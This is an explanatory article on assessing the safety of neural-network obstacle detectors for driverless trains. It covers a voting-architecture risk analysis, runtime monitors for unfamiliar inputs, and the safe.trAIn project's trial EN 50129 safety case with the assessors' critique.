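*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies voting to obstacle detection on freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The target is 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, which the paper associates with SIL 3.

One design has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and another that uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is free.

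They modelled one module as a Markov chain, in which the system moves between states at set rates. The states follow an image through sensing, recognition, communication and voting, and errors can occur at each stage. A program adds up the probabilities of every route to an undetected obstacle. They left the channels' miss rates as variables, so anyone can insert better figures later. Sensor and voter faults mattered very little.

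Based on published performance, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or receives degraded images twice a day. The main result is then simple to reproduce:

- one module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles;
- all three modules miss 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹;
- the hazard rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

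This is almost 300 times better than the target. The paper also gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, although its inputs give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This discrepancy does not affect the final rate.

The result depends on the six channels failing independently. If all six miss one obstacle in 800,000 for a shared reason, those misses alone exceed the target. To show by testing that shared misses are rare enough, a supplier would need about 2.5 million obstacle encounters without one.

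Gleirscher and colleagues propose a different test for the two channels in a module. They identify the pixels that each channel relied on and use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are related. This could reveal channels that work in much the same way, but finding that the pixels are unrelated is not good evidence that the channels' misses are unrelated. One channel could rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, and both could still miss someone dressed in white against snow. The three modules are supposed to be independent because they use different training and software. That is a reason to expect some diversity, but it does not measure how diverse the modules are.

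They also propose a way to look for types of obstacle that the network has never learned. Engineers group the images that the network recognises as obstacles, then draw random test images until every group has appeared. They continue until an overlooked type would probably have appeared too. Rare types still require many images, about 30,000 for a type that makes up one obstacle in 10,000.

Voting also makes unnecessary stops more frequent, because a false alarm from any channel stops the train. If each of the six channels gives one false alarm per 1,000 km, at different times, the train stops unnecessarily about every 167 km.

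According to Gleirscher and colleagues, EN 50129 accepts redundancy arguments only for random hardware faults. They conclude that a supplier can't certify the design under the railway standards alone and would also need ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. That standard allows a safety case to include remaining errors from training, but it does not supply the missing evidence of independence.

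### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also watch for images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The EU project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, developed such monitors for cars, spacecraft and trains. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, a progress report in the EU's research database, describes three situations they should detect:

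- the input differs from the training data, for example when a dog appears in front of a network trained only on people;
- the input looks familiar, but the network cannot give a trustworthy answer;
- the image contains too little information, for example because objects overlap.

The technical safety report would have to show what share of dangerous misses the monitor catches, and that the train can reach a safe state in time. Suppose a network misses 5% of people, and 60% of those misses involve unfamiliar images. A monitor that catches 90% of the misses on unfamiliar images, but none on familiar ones, still leaves a miss rate of 2.3%.

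False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. A monitor that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand, from a camera taking ten images a second, will raise 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false alarms but delay braking. If the monitor is itself a neural network, the supplier has to justify it like any other learned component.

SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the project's railway case, which combines learned and conventional software to detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors. By March 2024, the project had moved its case studies onto the intended computer and was preparing to assess them. CORDIS lists later project publications on running learned functions two or three times in diverse ways. In September 2025, the project partner exida Development published *Scenarios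 catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which includes railway situations. A supplier could use the catalogue to plan tests of a monitor, but would still have to measure, on its own trains, how many dangerous misses the monitor catches.

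## A trial safety case for a driverless regional train

From January 2022 to March 2025, the safe.trAIn project tried out many of these ideas on one train. Its partners built a prototype that uses neural networks to detect obstacles, wrote an example safety case for it modelled on EN 50129, and had assessors examine the result. The assessors considered the method promising, but found that the prototype did not detect obstacles well enough and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects.

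Siemens AG led the 16 partners, which included the train maker Siemens Mobility, the Fraunhofer research institutes, two universities, several software companies, the standards bodies DIN and VDE, and the testing companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland led the work on what a safety case would have to contain, and later assessed the one the project produced. An assessor on a real SIL 4 project should not be so closely involved. If this involvement affected the assessment, it probably made it more lenient, so there is little reason to discount the criticism.

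### Two tasks and a prototype

The prototype had to detect people on the track, whom the train could kill, and large obstacles such as fallen trees, rocks and cars, which could injure passengers if the train hit them. It could fail in at most 1% of encounters, a target far less strict than SIL 4. The partners began with detecting people in ideal conditions, because they could reuse data and knowledge from the car industry, and added large obstacles in the second half of the project.

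Meller and colleagues describe the main parts of the system:

1. Cameras and laser scanners record the scene ahead.
2. A neural network finds the rails in the camera image, and the software works out where the track runs in three dimensions.
3. Other networks look for people and large obstacles. One person detector classifies every pixel and separates individual people. Another has only three layers, which makes its answers easier to explain.
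4. A fusion stage combines the detections from different sensors and follows each object over time.
5. The software checks which of three zones the object is in. It only watches objects in the outer zone, prepares to react to those in the middle zone, and reacts immediately to anything in or next to the train's path.

The fusion stage combines two rules to balance missed obstacles against false alarms. One accepts an object if any single sensor reports it, and the other requires several sensors to agree. Monitors check the fused results, including whether objects behave consistently from one moment to the next.

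The large-obstacle detector builds on foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that someone else has trained, so the supplier does not need to collect huge numbers of pictures of fallen trees. However, the supplier did not choose the original training data and may not know what they contain.

### Testing mostly away from the railway

Test runs on a working railway are costly and hard to arrange, so the project built a virtual test field, which is software that feeds recorded or computer-generated scenes to the prototype and calculates how well it performs. The recordings came from the grounds of a railway company in Berlin-Spandau, where a vehicle with sensors approached dummies of people and cars.

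Engineers described the tests at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a person stands on the track in daylight". A logical scenario gives ranges, perhaps 100 to 600 m for the distance and 1.0 to 1.9 m for the person's height. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, say 350 m and 1.2 m. An assessor can then see which part of the operational design domain (ODD) each test covers. Someone still has to choose the ranges and decide how many values are enough.

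Test data arrived late, according to Röhrig. The assessors therefore started late, the final safety case was ready only towards the end, and the project needed three extra months.

### A safety case on two levels

The project kept the structure of EN 50129 for the system as a whole. It added material on machine learning, the results of separate safety cases for the learned components, and a table of the steps needed in each phase of a learned component's life.

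The argument had five "pillars": a controlled development process, different ways of detecting the same obstacle, an understanding of why the system reacts as it does, tests, and monitoring in service. Each was supposed to make up for weaknesses in the others. That works only if the weaknesses are unrelated, but a shortage of data weakens the tests, the understanding of the system and the monitoring at the same time.

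The project carried out some of the usual railway analysis only as an example. Engineers studied failure modes and their effects for the whole architecture and for four components: the camera, the track detection and two fusion stages. They did not separately analyse the detectors for people and large obstacles, on which the safety argument depends most.

For the learned components, the project organised the argument around 22 concerns. A concern here is a problem specific to AI that could make a system less safe. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, go through the whole list and say which ones the project had an answer to:

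| Area | Concerns with a proposed answer | Concerns left open |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and documents | ODD specification, performance requirements, development documents, transparency to stakeholders | – |
| Data | Untrustworthy sources, poor understanding of the data, bias, inaccurate labels, poor coverage, wrong division into training and test data | Synthetic data |
| Model | Poor design choices, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Rare cases, uncertainty |
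| Integration and operation | AI-related hardware problems, integration, operational data | Data drift |

The last of the 22 is concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes over time. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it irrelevant here because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime.

Zeller and Schnitzer propose methods, such as robustness tests or expert reviews, that could resolve many of the 17 concerns in the middle column. The supplier of a real train would still have to apply these methods and meet a limit for each.

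### From a concern to a requirement

Developers deal with each concern in four steps. They decide whether it applies, break it into sub-goals for their system, write pass-or-fail requirements, and apply measurements and countermeasures until the system meets them. Robustness, for example, includes coping with fog for a train on a regional line, but not for a vehicle that stays inside a factory.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a measurement. To guard against poor design choices, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* suggests that at least *n* independent experts review and approve the reasons for each choice. This gives a yes-or-no answer, but choosing *n* is a matter of judgement. Numerical limits also require judgement, because a component may meet its own limit without anyone knowing how this affects the safety of the whole train. The method therefore calls for safety, AI and railway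 experts to judge the results together.

Meller and colleagues formulated one goal with three sub-goals to address inaccurate data labels. The project team then developed a labelling process with manual inspections and automatic checks, and tested how label accuracy affected the detector. Siemens Mobility also uses the process outside the project.

The following version is invented, but it shows how the pieces fit together:

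| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone labels people in the same way | Two labellers working separately agree on at least 98% of people | Comparison of the two sets of labels |
| Few wrong or missing labels remain | A second check of 2,000 people finds at most 20 errors | Inspection report |
| The remaining errors do not distort the test | Correcting them changes the measured miss rate by at most 0.1 percentage points | Test results before and after correction |

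The third requirement is easy to leave out. Suppose the test images show 1,000 people. The labellers overlook 8 of them, and the detector misses 15, including the same 8. The test software checks the detector against only the 992 labelled people and counts 7 misses, or 0.7%, so the detector meets the 1% limit even though its true miss rate is 1.5%.

More than 99% of these labels are correct, so they could meet the first two requirements. The remaining errors matter so much because labellers and detectors tend to overlook the same small, dark figures. The acceptable label error rate therefore depends on the miss rate the test must demonstrate.

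### The four open concerns

**Synthetic data.** A detector may react differently to a computer-generated person than to a real one. Researchers can measure differences between real and synthetic images, and Siemens Mobility developed a measure for comparing such data sets. But a detector can perform much better on one set of images than on another even when the two are similar by some measure. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that adequately shows how to rule out such a difference between real and synthetic data, and safe.trAIn could not do so either.

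**Rare cases.** The developers would have to find the unusual situations within the ODD and show that the detector handles them. In service, a monitor would also have to detect scenes unlike anything in the training data. In an April 2025 keynote, Marc Zeller of Siemens presented an experimental monitor that compares parts of an image with stored examples of everything in the ODD. It correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD. It also flags familiar things when their main features are out of view, such as a person in an unusual pose. This errs on the safe side, but the train would make little progress if it braked for every unfamiliar object.

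A detector's output can be uncertain because the train has left its intended operating conditions, the image is poor, or the training data contained too few similar cases. Meller and colleagues call the handling of uncertainty a core principle of the architecture, but Zeller and Schnitzer say that the project did not address it. Zeller's keynote helps reconcile the two accounts by describing the handling of uncertainty as partly implemented, for example in the fusion stage. The designers had a plan and built some of it, but did not show that it worked well enough.

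**Data drift** occurs when conditions on the line gradually move away from those in the training data, for example because a station gets new lighting. A monitor would have to detect this during operation, along with any serious drop in performance. Published methods exist for both, but the project did not apply them to the train. A drop in performance is especially hard to detect because nobody on a driverless train can say what the detector has missed.

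All four open concerns are about how far good test results still hold on a real line. Many of the other 18 have more to do with careful work and documentation, which railway suppliers already know how to do, so the open concerns are more serious than a count of four out of 22 suggests.

### Section 2½

If a detector misses a crouching person while all its hardware is working, the failure doesn't fit well into either Section 2 of a technical safety report, on correct operation, or Section 3, on the effects of faults.

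Röhrig considers the usual methods for the second section insufficient for learned components. Developers can't prevent the new kinds of systematic error as they would in a conventional program, or find them by analysis, so they have to discover them through targeted tests. The safety case therefore depends more on testing, although no set of tests covers every situation.

For this reason, the project added a "Section 2½" to the technical safety report. It covers uncertainties about how a learned system behaves, above all the dangerous errors that testers have found but developers could not remove. An engineer can usually correct the faulty rule in a conventional program, but retraining a network may fix one error and cause another, as it did in the four-cell example.

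An entry in this section might look like this (all details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | The detector misses people sitting on a rail with their backs to the train |
| Test result | 4 misses in 40 encounters (10%) |
| Attempted repair | Retraining removed 3 of the 4 misses but caused new ones among people in rain capes, so the developers kept the old version |
| Share of all encounters | About 2% |
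| Contribution to the overall miss rate | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2 percentage points, out of 1 permitted |

Both numbers behind this seemingly acceptable contribution are uncertain. With 4 misses in 40 encounters, the true miss rate for these people could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The 2% is also an estimate. If people sitting on the rail made up 10% of encounters, this error alone would use up the entire 1%, even at the measured miss rate. Röhrig also sees a problem with applying test error rates to real operation, because the tests are limited in number and may not be representative.

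In Section 2½, the supplier admits that a known defect can cause a hazard and argues that it will do so rarely enough for the reader of the safety case to accept. A conventional supplier lists the known defects and explains why none of them can cause a hazard. Admitting the defect is more honest than hiding the error in an average, and it gives the assessor something specific to question. But a supplier could also use the section for errors it could have removed with more effort, so an assessor should ask for evidence that the supplier seriously tried to repair them.

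SIL 4 would leave very little room for such entries, because the overall miss rate must stay below 0.01% on the low-demand scale. If the detector missed 10% of the time in one kind of encounter, that kind would have to make up fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, even if the detector made no other errors.

### What the assessors found

Both TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD judged the prototype inadequate. TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* states that the prototype did not meet its functional requirements, especially the required detection range of 600 m. Röhrig and Walter (2025) state in the summary sheet to the TÜV Rheinland report that the prototype's poor detection performance rules out the intended use.

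The 600 m requirement is demanding but not excessive, since a train may need about 550 m to stop from 100 km/h.

The assessors also criticised the evidence:

- **Limits.** Röhrig found the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds unconvincing in places. Where a limit comes from expert judgement, as the method often requires, the supplier has to record the reasoning in enough detail for an outsider to check it.
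- **Tests.** It was doubtful whether there were enough tests, whether they represented real operation and whether the results were statistically significant.
- **Explanations.** Röhrig found that the interpretation of heat maps was highly subjective. Zeller and Schnitzer count lack of explainability among the concerns that existing methods can deal with, so the supplier and the assessor disagree about what counts as an explanation.
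- **Tools.** The project did not examine whether its tools were suitable for safety-related work, although a faulty training tool can damage the finished detector. TÜV NORD Systems adds that such faults are harder to discover than in conventional development.
- **Dissimilar channels.** The design included detection paths with and without AI, so that one could catch what the other missed. According to Röhrig, the project considered this concept but did not put it into practice. It was also unclear whether the components worked better together than separately.

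The project also produced new evaluation tools, including SafAIre, which the software company bridgefield developed. Engel and Ortmeier (2025), in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAIn)*, describe it as a system for evaluating AI models in a standardised way. Such a tool also needs checking, because it could make a poor detector look acceptable if it counts misses wrongly.

Because of the missing channels, one of the five pillars was mostly unimplemented. Meller and colleagues list learned detectors and several forms of fusion as the prototype's components, but no conventional obstacle detector. Nobody could therefore measure how often two dissimilar channels miss the same person, which is the most important number for an argument from redundancy.

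Siemens Mobility's account is milder. Meller and colleagues report that the TÜV companies found the general approach plausible and understandable, with a reservation because the system was only a prototype. This agrees with the assessors' comments on the method. Meller and colleagues also write that the project successfully validated its technical concepts in realistic test scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the assessors' view that the detector is unusable for the task.

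### From checking rules to judging an argument

Both testing companies think the procedure could work in principle. Röhrig says suppliers would need to carry it out more fully and precisely, and TÜV NORD Systems asks above all for better proof that the measures are as effective as the supplier claims.

They also agree that the assessor's work changes. With a conventional system, much of the work is checking whether the supplier has followed established rules. For a learned component, the assessor has to understand the particular use and decide whether the argument is good enough, so the result depends more on their expertise.

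This seems unavoidable for now, but it has drawbacks. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same detector, and another country's authority would have less reason to rely on either. Suppliers could also look for the more lenient assessor. Agreeing on the limits and test conditions before anyone sees the results would help, because an assessor who objects to a threshold after the detector has passed is under much more pressure to give way.

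Meller and colleagues say that the assessment provides a framework for later ones under EN 50129. Röhrig is more cautious about reuse. The project tailored its procedure to one application and covered only the parts of the safety case that the assessors could check, so other projects can't adopt the procedure unchanged.

### How much one prototype can show

The trial shows that engineers can write an EN 50129-format safety case for a learned component, and that assessors can find specific faults in it. It also exposed gaps that are easy to miss in a plan, such as the unexamined tools. The process rejected an inadequate detector, which counts in its favour.

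That was an easy case, however, because the detector fell well short. A detector with a true miss rate close to 1% would be a harder test, because the verdict would depend on the labels, the sample and the choice of threshold. The trial can't show whether the method would distinguish a detector with a 0.8% miss rate from one with a 1.5% miss rate.

It also does not show why the evidence was weak. Röhrig suggests that limited resources and data may have contributed, in which case a larger project might do much better. But some problems, such as finding every important rare case, may remain however much a supplier spends. Testing a conventional detector on the same obstacles would have helped to distinguish the difficulties caused by machine learning from those caused by having to see a person 600 m away.

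### After the project

The partners were still publishing results in 2026, and *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn*, VDE's final report (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 27 March. Röhrig and Walter want additions to EN 50126 and EN 50129, such as special sections for assessing the uncertainty of AI. CENELEC's list of changes in the 2026 edition of EN 50129 includes no such additions.

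Europe's Rail has accepted the overall architecture of the detection system as a reference. Siemens Mobility has carried the ODD work over to AutomatedTrain, a project on trains that drive themselves to and from where they are parked. AutomatedTrain does not use AI for obstacle detection.
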